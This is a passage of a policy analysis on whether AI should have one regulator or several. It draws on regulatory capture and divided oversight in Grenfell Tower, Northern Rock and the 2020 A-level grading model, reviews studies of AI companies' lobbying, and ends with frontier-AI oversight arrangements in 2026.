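Inquiries usually follow disasters rather than quiet successes, so it is very hard to tell from them how much closeness to industry increases risk. Suppose that 80 of 100 regulators hire many of their staff from the companies they oversee, and that this makes no difference to safety. If disasters happen under ten of the regulators at random, about eight of the ten inquiries will find close ties to industry. A reader of the ten reports might conclude that close ties cause disasters, unless they also checked the other 90 regulators and found that close ties were just as common there.

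Investigators also search harder after a disaster than anyone does in normal times. They may read years of emails, and most large organisations would have something embarrassing in theirs. The findings get more publicity too. The Lake Charles investigation started from an anonymous letter in 2008, but the acting inspector general released the report early because of the oil spill. Without the spill, few people outside the agency would have heard about the football trip.

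A list of single regulators that failed also cannot show that two would have done better. The same limit applies to failed two-regulator systems, which include Japan's double-checking system, although people usually cite Fukushima as a case of one captured ministry.

Comparisons within a case are more informative. In March 2019 many authorities faced the same aircraft, the same two crashes and much the same public evidence, so we can learn something about the authorities from their different decisions. Researchers could look for similar comparisons where nothing went wrong, such as products that one country's regulator refused and another's approved. Many of those refusals would turn out to be mistakes or matters of taste. Kelsey's refusal of thalidomide is famous because the drug was sold in other countries, where the harm it did showed what she had prevented.

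## Case reports: divided oversight and people sent round in circles

Grenfell Tower in London and the bank Northern Rock each had several overseers, and after both disasters investigators concluded that responsibility had been badly divided. Like the disasters in the previous section, these cases cannot show how often divided oversight fails, but they show in detail how gaps in responsibility arise. At Grenfell, those gaps and undue industry influence made each other worse.

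### Who was responsible for the walls of Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of council flats, and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, and had put combustible insulation behind them. The public inquiry into the fire published its final report in September 2024. It described a system in which many bodies had some responsibility for the safety of such walls:

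- The housing ministry wrote the building regulations and the official guidance on how to meet them.
- The business ministry oversaw the law on products, which local trading standards officers enforced.
- The Home Office was responsible for the fire and rescue services.
- Councils' building control officers checked building work, in competition with private inspectors whom developers could hire instead.
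- Private organisations tested and certified products for a fee from the manufacturers.
- The United Kingdom Accreditation Service checked the certifiers.

This was mostly *divided oversight*, since each body had its own part of the work. The people who refurbished the tower had divided their responsibilities even less clearly. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor each assumed that someone else was dealing with fire safety. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *The Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report and its potential impact* (2024) quotes the accusation of a "merry-go-round of buck passing", which was aimed at public bodies as well as companies.

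The council's building control officers were supposed to catch such mistakes. They signed off the refurbishment without properly checking that the new walls met the regulations.

### How the testers and certifiers failed

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997. In 2014 it tested a wall containing insulation made by Celotex. Fire-resistant boards in critical places helped the wall pass, but BRE did not mention them in its report on the test. The Inquiry found that Celotex had set out to mislead its customers and that BRE had been complicit.

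Arconic, which made the panels, had test results showing that they performed much worse when folded into the box shape later used at Grenfell than when riveted flat. The Inquiry concluded that Arconic deliberately concealed this danger. Arconic denies concealing information or misleading anyone. The British Board of Agrément, a leading certifier, issued a misleading certificate for the panels in 2008. According to the Inquiry, the board had failed to reconcile its need to attract paying customers with its duty to be rigorous.

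In 2009 an organisation that represented councils' own building control teams and also certified products wrongly stated that a Kingspan insulation could count as a material of limited combustibility. A small amount of this insulation was later used on Grenfell Tower. A Kingspan employee joked in an email that the company had sent so much test data that the certifier had convinced itself.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture fits some of these cases better than others. Celotex acted deliberately, BRE went along with it, and the public lost the protection that an honest test would have given. The British Board of Agrément's failure over Arconic's panels is a less clear case, because Arconic had withheld information from the board, as Boeing had from the FAA. Still, the board depended on fees, so it had a reason not to ask hard questions, much like the auditors in Gujarat whom factories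 chose and paid.

The housing ministry's failures had more to do with politics. In 2001 it commissioned a test in which panels of this type burned violently, but it neither published the result nor tightened its guidance. After a fire at another London block killed six people in 2009, a coroner asked the ministry to review the guidance, but it had not finished by 2017. The Inquiry blamed a drive to cut regulation that led officials to ignore or delay even matters of life and death. Ministers had their own reasons for cutting regulation, though industry may have welcomed it.

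### Why fragmentation and capture went together

Although the system had many bodies, a manufacturer could influence most of them at once because they relied on the same few documents. A manufacturer with a favourable certificate did not have to persuade the architect, the contractor and the building control officer separately, since all three could treat the certificate as proof that somebody competent had checked the product. The accreditation service was supposed to ensure that this checking was competent, but the Inquiry found that the service's own checks lacked rigour.

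Fragmentation also made the weak certificates harder to detect, because nobody had a duty to put together what each organisation knew. The laboratory had seen the test, the manufacturer knew about the results it had not disclosed, and the ministry knew how badly similar panels had burned in 2001.

Citing Grenfell only as a case against having several regulators, or only as a case of capture, is therefore misleading. Merging the public bodies while leaving manufacturers to choose their certifiers would have kept the bad incentive. Independent certifiers would have helped with the products, but the contractors would still have been confused about who was responsible for the design.

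### The plan for a single construction regulator

The Inquiry recommended one construction regulator to take over most of these functions. It would oversee products and building control, license contractors to work on higher-risk buildings, and test and certify products itself. The Inquiry also recommended that one minister be responsible for fire safety.

The UK government accepted the single regulator in principle in February 2025, as its *Annual Report February 2026* (2026) records. However, it will not let the regulator test products or issue certificates, because this would create a new conflict of interest, according to the government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026). A regulator that had certified a dangerous panel might be reluctant to admit its mistake. The government plans instead to license private certifiers and supervise them more closely. It is unclear how far manufacturers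 will still be able to shop around for a lenient one.

Progress on the single regulator has been slow. In January 2026 the UK government took a first step by moving the Building Safety Regulator, which approves work on higher-risk buildings, out of the Health and Safety Executive. By May 2026, nearly nine years after the fire, it was still analysing 184 responses to its consultation on the single regulator's design, and it planned to legislate later in the Parliament. It had already moved responsibility for fire safety from the Home Office to the housing ministry.

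The Building Safety Regulator has also shown how a single body can become a bottleneck. The UK government says a new way of working cut the average approval time for new building applications by 15 weeks from June 2025. That reduction is longer than the 12-week legal target for such decisions, so the earlier delays must have been severe. These are the government's own figures, and they do not show whether the approved buildings are safer.

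The government is merging regulators, but it is also considering a separate organisation to investigate serious building safety incidents. Like the split that Hiriart and colleagues recommend, this would keep the construction regulator from investigating its own approvals. The regulator would still be one of the housing ministry's agencies, so a future government that wanted fewer rules could pressure it through the housing minister.

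### Northern Rock and the three authorities

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that depended heavily on short-term borrowing from other financial institutions. In August 2007 those institutions became reluctant to lend. Britain had divided responsibility for dealing with such a crisis among the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks. The table shows what each knew and could do.

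| Authority | What it knew | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| FSA | In July it had told Northern Rock it was unhappy with the bank's tests of how it would cope in a crisis. On 13 August the bank warned that it would be in trouble if markets stayed frozen. | Demand changes at the bank, but not lend to it |
| Bank of England | In April it had warned that banks' reliance on market borrowing was a potential risk. Its governor heard about Northern Rock on 14 August. | Lend in an emergency, with the Treasury's authorisation, but not supervise individual banks |
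| Treasury | It had known for years that the plans for a failing bank were incomplete. The chancellor heard about Northern Rock on 15 August. | Authorise support and guarantee deposits, but not take over a bank without a new law |

The authorities did share information, and by 15 August all three knew that Northern Rock was in danger. But their heads did not hold a joint meeting about it until 3 September. In the meantime, the authorities hoped that markets would recover or another bank would buy Northern Rock.

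By 10 September it was clear the bank would need an emergency loan. The authorities planned to announce the loan a week later, but the BBC reported it at 8.30 p.m. on 13 September, according to the Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. The next morning customers began queuing to take out their savings, in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. They withdrew about £4.6 billion over a few days. On 17 September the Treasury promised to guarantee their deposits, and the queues disappeared.

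The three authorities had already found the gap in their plans by rehearsing financial crises from 2004 onwards, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). They needed to work out how to deal with an insolvent bank whose failure could spread, and which of them would do it. The Treasury did not make this a priority while the economy was doing well, and began work on a public consultation only in early 2007.

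The Treasury clearly had some responsibility here, and it chose to work on other plans first. A single authority could have made the same choice, even though this case looks like the *regulatory commons* described earlier, in which each body has little reason to take on a shared problem.

### What Parliament found about who was in charge

In January 2008 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the arrangements between the three authorities had failed significantly and lacked "a clear leadership structure". It thought the authorities should have announced the loan within hours of deciding on it. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2009) also found that the three authorities' roles were not well enough defined and that "it was not clear who was in charge".

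The law made the Treasury responsible for authorising the use of public money, but it did not specify who should lead the response before anybody asked for money, or who should prepare the public announcement. A country could have the same problem with AI if its law specified which minister can ban a model but not which office must gather the evidence and recommend a ban.

Neither committee wanted one authority to do everything. The Treasury Committee opposed dismantling the three-part system and valued "creative tension" between regulators. It wanted a single authority to handle failing banks, but not the FSA, because it wanted to preserve that tension. It proposed giving the job to a new office under a deputy governor of the Bank of England.

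Divided authority made the Northern Rock crisis harder to manage, but poor supervision by the FSA, the single regulator of British financial services, had helped to cause it. In June 2007 the FSA let Northern Rock use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. The bank then raised its dividend by 30 per cent, weeks before it ran short of funding. The Treasury Committee put most of the blame on the bank's directors.

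A better test of the three-part system came a year later, when another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, got into difficulty. The same three authorities were still in charge, but they did better this time. They had already been watching the bank, and an emergency law now let the Treasury take over a failing bank or transfer it to a new owner. The National Audit Office considered these powers crucial to the Treasury's quick response. The authorities had also learned from Northern Rock, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the law and how much from experience.

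In 2009 the government proposed turning the three authorities' standing committee into a Council for Financial Stability. The Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) called the changes "largely cosmetic" and said that responsibility for financial stability was still unclear. In 2013 Britain abolished the FSA and divided its work between a bank supervisor within the Bank of England and a separate conduct regulator. The reform did not reduce the number of bodies, but it made a new committee at the Bank clearly responsible for risks to the whole financial system.

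Mayes and Wood draw a similar conclusion in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*. They leave open which institution should deal with failing banks, but insist that one must have explicit responsibility. They also list other changes that would have made a run unlikely, including better deposit insurance. At the time, the British scheme fully covered only the first £2,000 of a customer's savings, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money even if they trusted the authorities to cooperate.

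The problem would be worse for a company that operates in many countries. Mayes and Wood calculate that a bank active in ten countries could involve at least 30 authorities, if each country had a finance ministry, a central bank and one supervisor. They doubt that such a group could act quickly without a leader. A dangerous release of Larch 4 could involve even more authorities, since people in almost every country might use it.

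### A complaint with nowhere to go

Organisations can at least phone each other in a crisis, but a person with a complaint may not know which bodies exist, and each body may have a good legal reason to send that person elsewhere.

The clearest British example involving an automated decision is from 2020, when the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers in England predicted their A-level students' grades and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model from Ofqual, the exams regulator, then adjusted the grades, relying heavily on each school's past results. It lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, so a strong student at a school with weak past results could lose a university place.

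Suppose such a student wanted to complain that the model had treated her unfairly. The rules on results day would have taken her along this route:

1. Her school could check whether it had sent the right information. If it had, the school had made no mistake to correct.
2. The exam board had issued the grade, but it accepted appeals only from schools. It could consider whether somebody had used the wrong data or whether the school's past results were a poor guide to the whole year group. It would not consider whether the model was wrong about one student.
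3. Ofqual could review how the board had handled an appeal from the school. It had also designed the model, so a student who objected to the model would be complaining to its author.
4. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which restricts important decisions made solely by automated means. It told students to take concerns about their data to the exam boards first. Ofqual's position was that the grades were not automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part.

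At the second step, the board had to check that it had applied the model correctly, but nobody had to decide whether the correctly calculated grade was fair to this student. Sending the complaint on to Ofqual or the ICO could not give either of them that duty, so each office could follow its own rules and still leave her without an answer.

Two days before the results, the government promised that students could also appeal using their mock exam grades. Ofqual published rules for this on the Saturday after results day and withdrew them within hours. On the Monday, after protests and threats of legal action, the government and Ofqual let students have their teachers' grades wherever the model had given lower ones.

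This case was unusually visible because hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same day. A person who loses a job interview or a loan because of an automated decision isn't part of such a large group affected at once. The case also doesn't show that a single regulator would have avoided the problem, since Ofqual was already the only exams regulator and a merged body would have lacked the same duty.

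Evidence about ordinary AI complaints is thinner. A 2023 legal analysis published by the Ada Lovelace Institute used hypothetical cases to test how well British law protects people from AI harms. It found large gaps, partly because people can struggle to discover the harm or afford to go to court. Because the cases were hypothetical, the analysis can identify missing rights but can't show how many people have looked for help and given up.

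The institute also held a roundtable on the government's plan to have existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors. Cantwell-Corn, in *Ada Lovelace Institute roundtable on the AI White Paper*, reports that some participants thought ordinary complaints systems were already failing, with backlogs in the courts and weaknesses in ombudsman schemes. The plan gave regulators new responsibilities without new powers or clear funding. Participants at a similar event, described in the ODI's *Principles and power*, were fairly evenly divided over the lack of an overall AI regulator, but one thought complaints and redress needed "a stronger centralised response". Participants at both events knew the system well, but they were not a sample of complainants.

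### One front door for several regulators

The obvious remedy is a single place to complain. People who favour several regulators can reply that this does not require a single regulator, and British finance is evidence for their view. Since 2001 the Financial Ombudsman Service has handled customers' complaints about banks, insurers and other financial firms, taking over from several separate schemes. When Britain replaced the FSA with two regulators in 2013, customers could still complain to the same ombudsman.

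A firm normally has eight weeks to answer a complaint. If it doesn't, or if the customer rejects the answer, the customer can go to the ombudsman for free. The ombudsman can order compensation, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The deadline prevents a firm from keeping a customer waiting indefinitely by not replying.

Some people have been unable to use even the ombudsman. Fraudsters often trick victims into sending money to an account at another bank. Until the regulator changed the rules in January 2019, a victim generally could not complain to the ombudsman about the bank that received the money, because the victim was not that bank's customer. The stranger who gives Larch 4 a password, in the example at the start, would have the same problem with an AI ombudsman that served only Larch's customers.

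Another remedy is to make the organisations coordinate, as regulations for the National Health Service and social care in England have done since 2009. When a complaint involves more than one organisation, they must try to agree which will take the lead, and the complainant should receive a coordinated reply. A patient whose hospital and council blame each other for a badly planned discharge should therefore not have to pursue both.

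The duty did not solve the problem on its own. A 2013 government-commissioned review of hospital complaints by Ann Clwyd and Tricia Hart reported that patients still found the system complicated and wanted organisations to deal with complaints in a more joined-up way. The review collected people's experiences and did not compare complaints before and after the duty took effect, so it can't show whether the duty helped. One weakness of the duty is that it only requires bodies to try to agree on which of them will lead. A stricter rule could make whichever body receives a complaint responsible for it until another accepts it in writing, and give the complainant one reference number throughout.

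Britain's forum for digital regulators does not yet do this. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in 2020, brings together the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The law firm Lewis Silkin, which reported on the forum's AI event in March 2026, describes the forum as voluntary. Ofcom's chief executive, who chairs the forum, acknowledged that problems could fall between regulators and said they wanted to "build up the muscle fibre of working together".

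In 2024 the forum began a year-long pilot of a single point of contact for companies. Businesses with a new AI or digital product could put one question to all four regulators and get a joint answer. The pilot shows that separate regulators can offer a single point of contact when they want to. People harmed by a product need one at least as much, and they usually have less legal help.

Giving the forum a legal basis might help. At the ODI event, a participant who had worked with a regulator warned that an overloaded body will put its legal duties ahead of anything it merely has to take into account. Voluntary cooperation is likely to suffer most when all the regulators are busy, as they would be after a serious accident with a widely used AI model.

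A shared front door would therefore help, but it isn't enough. With one office to complain to, the A-level student would have saved time and learned sooner that nobody could consider her complaint. To help her, the office would have needed the power to look at her case or to order a named body to do so by a fixed date. Somebody also needs to notice when many people have the same complaint. Some British consumer groups can already make a "super-complaint" about a market on behalf of many people, and participants in the discussion that Cantwell-Corn describes suggested something similar for AI. They also warned against leaving charities to find the harms that regulators and companies should be looking for.

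## Studies of AI companies' influence on their own regulation

Researchers who study AI companies' influence on regulation have mostly worked from interviews, news reports and public documents, whereas investigators of the Boeing crashes and the Grenfell fire could read companies' internal emails. There is now a detailed study based on each of the three sources. These studies show how companies try to influence policy better than they show whether the companies succeed, and none compares a company's success with one regulator to its success with several.

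### What policy experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans who worked in Congress, universities, think tanks or advocacy groups. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. The table gives the six most common answers.

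| Channel | Example | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university research, or lending it computers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of how a model was trained | 9 |
| Status | Presenting engineers in the industry as the only real experts | 7 |
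| Media capture | Paying for sponsored articles | 7 |

These figures reflect which channels the experts thought of and don't measure which channel changed the most laws. The sample was small and not random, and people who see a list may pick items they would not have thought of themselves.

Most of the experts did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, and none suggested that companies were then trying to influence the structure of regulation, such as which body would have which powers. But by 2026, at least one chief executive was reportedly discussing with the president who should run a new regulator.

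The remedies Wei and colleagues emphasize most are technical expertise in government and non-industry funding for researchers and auditors. They also suggest stricter rules on officials' later jobs, disclosure of lobbyists' meetings, and letting civil society groups take part before a law is drafted. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough, and many thought little could be done about officials who come to share the industry's outlook. Consultation also takes time, and limits on job moves can keep out people who understand the technology.

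### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of influence in 100 news articles, which came from two sources:

- The researchers drew 25 articles at random from a collection of 100 that they had built up by sharing news with one another. They used these to test their categories.
- They found the other 75 through a systematic search covering the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search produced 24,629 results. Keeping only Reuters articles with relevant words in the title left 683, the researchers judged 181 of those suitable by their titles, and they sampled 75.

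The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as coming from around these events, but only 75 of them do.

The researchers sorted tactics into 27 "mechanisms", including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers, sponsorship of events and exaggeration of what AI can do. Two of them read each article separately and agreed on a final list. They recorded 249 instances and found none in 11 of the Reuters articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate or knowledge, and breaches or disputed readings of existing law. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

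The results depended heavily on which articles were used. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles in the researchers' own collection and 3 per cent of those from Reuters. For the "revolving door", where people move between government and the companies it regulates, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. The researchers had built their collection from articles about influence on regulation, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary coverage. However, the Reuters search looked for titles containing words such as "antitrust", which probably brought in more legal disputes.

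The two readers also often disagreed at first. They recorded the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They corrected simple mistakes and clarified definitions through discussion, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires the industry to have deliberately turned policy away from the public interest. If Larch trains Larch 4 on books without permission, it may have broken copyright law, but it has not influenced a regulator. A minister who repeats an industry argument may just agree with it.

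Press reports are good evidence that certain tactics exist and that companies use particular arguments to justify them, but poor evidence of how common each tactic is, because a successful private meeting may never be reported. Reuters articles from around the French summit in 2025 described about three mechanisms each, compared with about two in the earlier periods. This may be because companies became more active or because reporters became more interested.

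Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Measuring the effect on rules would require comparing what companies asked for with how successive drafts changed, including requests that changed nothing.

### Influence in several places at once

Adding regulators will protect the public less if companies can influence many of them at once. Birhane and colleagues found some evidence that companies combine tactics. In the 55 articles that mentioned attempts to shape debate or knowledge, each attempt appeared alongside an average of 1.2 tactics of other kinds. The researchers conclude that public campaigns often ran at the same time as quieter activity.

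However, these studies counted tactics, not regulators. If an article reported that Larch had bought advertisements calling long tests red tape and had met privately with the head of the safety institute, that would be two tactics aimed at one regulator. The tactics in an article could also be used by different companies.

There is more direct evidence that the industry as a whole seeks influence in several places. Wei and colleagues cite disclosures showing that AI lobbying grew in Washington and the American states in 2023, and the revolving-door cases in the news articles came from the United States, Britain and France. This evidence shows that companies can afford to approach several governments, but not that they get their way as often as they would with only one.

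A second regulator would raise the cost of advocacy more clearly than that of the other five channels in the table above, because Larch would have to hold private meetings with both regulators. It would not have to repeat an advertising campaign, or a research grant whose results both regulators read. Advocacy was also the second most commonly named channel, so the extra cost could still be worthwhile.

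A better study would record, for each attempt at influence, the company, the rule, the body approached, what the company wanted and the outcome. Researchers could then check whether companies succeed less often when the body they approach cannot decide alone.

### The evidence companies give to regulators

American agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before finalizing it. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control over the decision. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and used language models to find the sources each comment cited.

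Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four, while a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research through public comments. It is also consistent with the earlier interviews, where only one of Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned information overload. But companies can supply information in other ways, such as through meetings and their own test results. The website category also ranges from blog posts to technical reports, so a company that cites few research articles may still be submitting technical material.

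Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of the organisations they examined cited their own work at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations. Ten were businesses, 13 were civil society groups, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. Of the research that universities cited, 40 per cent was their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. However, 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, a larger share than for universities, so a regulator relying on those papers would have had less outside checking to go on.

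Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite a wide range of sources, and call businesses "issue advocates". The numbers are weak evidence for these labels, because a campaign group can cite 30 studies that all favour its own position. The researchers did not examine how commenters used each source. They also left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, so little can be learned from their sample about how ordinary people take part.

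The study also does not show whether the comments changed anything. Tran and colleagues describe separate research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to protect the rule against a legal challenge, so a company whose comment appears in the final document did not necessarily get the change it wanted.

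### Lobbyists, election money and jobs

Lobbying figures show how hard an industry is trying to influence policy. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of Washington lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Europe, 77 per cent of the registered meetings about AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. These figures predate the largest political fights over frontier AI, and they count people and meetings rather than results. The lobbyist count may also treat someone who spends one day a year on AI the same as someone who works on nothing else.

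Election spending has since become more prominent. Birhane and colleagues cite an August 2025 New York Times report that Silicon Valley had pledged $200 million to new pro-AI "super PACs", American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. This spending may have broader effects than lobbying one agency, because a politician who owes an election victory to it could influence the budgets and leaders of every federal regulator.

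Several well-known people have moved between government and AI companies. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The aide's move may have contributed to this, but so may Microsoft's position as one of the largest companies in the field.

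Among the 100 news articles, Birhane and colleagues found ten high-profile revolving-door cases, including four in which officials held a stake in a company while in office. An official who owns part of a company has a current reason to favour it, while a former employee may know where to look for problems. The banking research found that state supervisors whose staff often moved to finance were stricter on average, so job moves alone are weak evidence of capture. Wei and colleagues' experts disagreed about how serious the problem was in 2024, but some expected it to grow once AI rules took effect and people who understood them became more valuable to companies.

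### Accusations in opposite directions

Critics accuse AI companies of capture both when they support regulation and when they resist it. The first accusation goes back to Stigler. Suppose a law requires an audit that costs $50 million. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a large company with revenue of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a smaller rival that takes in $100 million. The large company might support the law because it burdens the rival more.

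Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed binding rules for frontier AI, including a waiting period before a new model is used to help build the next one. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the suspicion that the companies want to block new competitors. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) takes their statements more at face value and concludes that the companies do not trust themselves or one another in an unregulated race. The companies' statements are consistent with both readings.

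The use of AI rules against competitors came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' 2024 interviews. One expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars, since that already keeps small companies out. Another said that AI companies had not yet made enough commercial progress to be interested in such barriers, which is no longer true. The cost argument still has some force, though a rule could hold back a medium-sized company that is close to catching up.

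The opposite accusation is that companies use their influence to weaken or delay rules. According to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), Sacks, who has accused Anthropic of capture, told President Trump in the spring that voluntary testing of new models would become a licensing system in practice and slow releases. Trump postponed the order that would have set up the testing. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) makes a similar accusation against Sacks, a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, saying he steers policy to the industry's benefit. The project is a campaign group, and Sacks could have opposed the tests because he thought them harmful.

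Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, reportedly raised objections to a proposed national AI regulator when Trump called him in August 2026. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) attributes the account to Business Insider, which relied on a White House official. Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but argued that the people appointed to the regulator should share Trump's light-touch approach. The plan had not been dropped by early September, so the call is not evidence that Zuckerberg got what he wanted.

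If the account is right, it shows influence on the structure of regulation, which nobody reported in the 2024 interviews. A second regulator would offer little protection against such influence if the same president appointed the leaders of both. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, points out that industry would have run either of the bodies then under consideration. Zuckerberg was therefore objecting to a regulator that other critics would have considered too close to companies like his.

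Tran and colleagues cite *Anti-Regulatory AI*, a 2025 paper in which Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, Larch might publish an impressive method for testing Larch 4 and then argue that a legal duty to test is unnecessary. Even if the method were useful, publishing it could help Larch avoid that duty.

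Both accusations can be true of the same rule. A law could require so much paperwork that small companies give up, yet set tests so easy that every large company passes. But neither accusation is proof of capture. Amodei's plan was only a proposal, so it could at most have been an attempt at capture. Sacks would also need to show that the plan would leave the public worse off, not just that it might suit Anthropic.

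Companies may also have motives that fit neither accusation. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes executives who wanted a formal framework after the government had restricted models case by case. They may have wanted to know the rules in advance. Attention from politicians also doesn't always give companies influence. By October 2026, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a political liability, according to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026).

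### How to tell whether support for regulation is sincere

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, even if it hurt their own interests. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

The test is too strict. Larch might sincerely want every company to slow down but refuse to do so alone, because a less careful rival would overtake it. A fairer test would ask about steps Larch could take without waiting for its rivals, such as letting outside testers into its offices, publishing the results of failed tests, or signing a binding promise to pause if its competitors do the same. Refusing all of these would be harder to explain than refusing to slow down alone.

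Other evidence would also help:

- Private lobbying: Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Records of meetings and proposed amendments would show whether Larch asks officials to weaken the rules it praises.
- Small rivals: a company that mainly wants to block competitors should resist an exemption for small developers, or public money to help them comply. A company worried about safety should accept either, unless the exempted models are themselves dangerous.
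- Changes in fortune: Larch has an obvious reason to support a 90-day wait when a rival is ahead. Its support is more convincing if it continues once Larch has taken the lead.
- Enforcement: companies can easily support a rule that has never cost them anything. The best evidence comes after a regulator has used the rule to delay one of their own products.

None of these tests can show whether a rule is good. One of Wei and colleagues' experts suggested that large companies may want to make their existing practices law so that competitors have to meet the same standard. That would be self-serving, but the public would still gain if the practices were good and the competitors had been careless. A sincere executive can also propose a bad rule. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI, a position that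 doesn't depend on knowing their motives.

Having several regulators could make some of this evidence easier to collect. If Larch told the safety institute that eight weeks of testing was essential and told the cybersecurity agency that three weeks was plenty, the two bodies could find the contradiction by comparing records. A single regulator could make a similar comparison between what Larch tells it and what Larch tells regulators abroad.

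## How frontier AI is overseen in practice, 2025–2026

Neither the United States nor Britain has a single regulator for frontier AI. The European Union comes closer, with an AI Office that oversees the most capable models for all 27 member countries. The table shows who was responsible for the main oversight functions in early December 2026, with California as the example of an American state.

| Function | US federal government | California | EU | UK |
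|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | No binding safety standard | Developers publish their own safety frameworks and must follow them | AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice | No binding standard for frontier models |
| Access and testing | By agreement with developers | No power in its frontier AI law | AI Office can demand both | By agreement with developers |
| Receiving incident reports | No general duty to report | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | No general duty to report |
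| Ordering a stop | Commerce Department, through export controls | No power in its frontier AI law | AI Office | No power for the AI Security Institute |
| Fines | None specific to frontier AI | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None specific to frontier AI |

### Early access to models in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about models that are good at hacking. The director of the NSA, a US intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It sets up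 a clearinghouse for software flaws, but not one for incidents that AI systems cause.

Six bodies helped design the scheme: the Treasury, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency, two White House offices and the Commerce Department's standards institute. They bring different expertise, but all answer to the same president, so they are not really independent of one another.

The early-access period shrank while officials were drafting the order. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Companies evidently tried to influence the order, but this does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because nobody has shown that the companies caused the change or that 30 days is too short to protect the public.

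The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most of the testing. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same. The institute prefers this voluntary system because it expects future administrations to use any compulsory one as a political tool.

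### Two releases in June 2026

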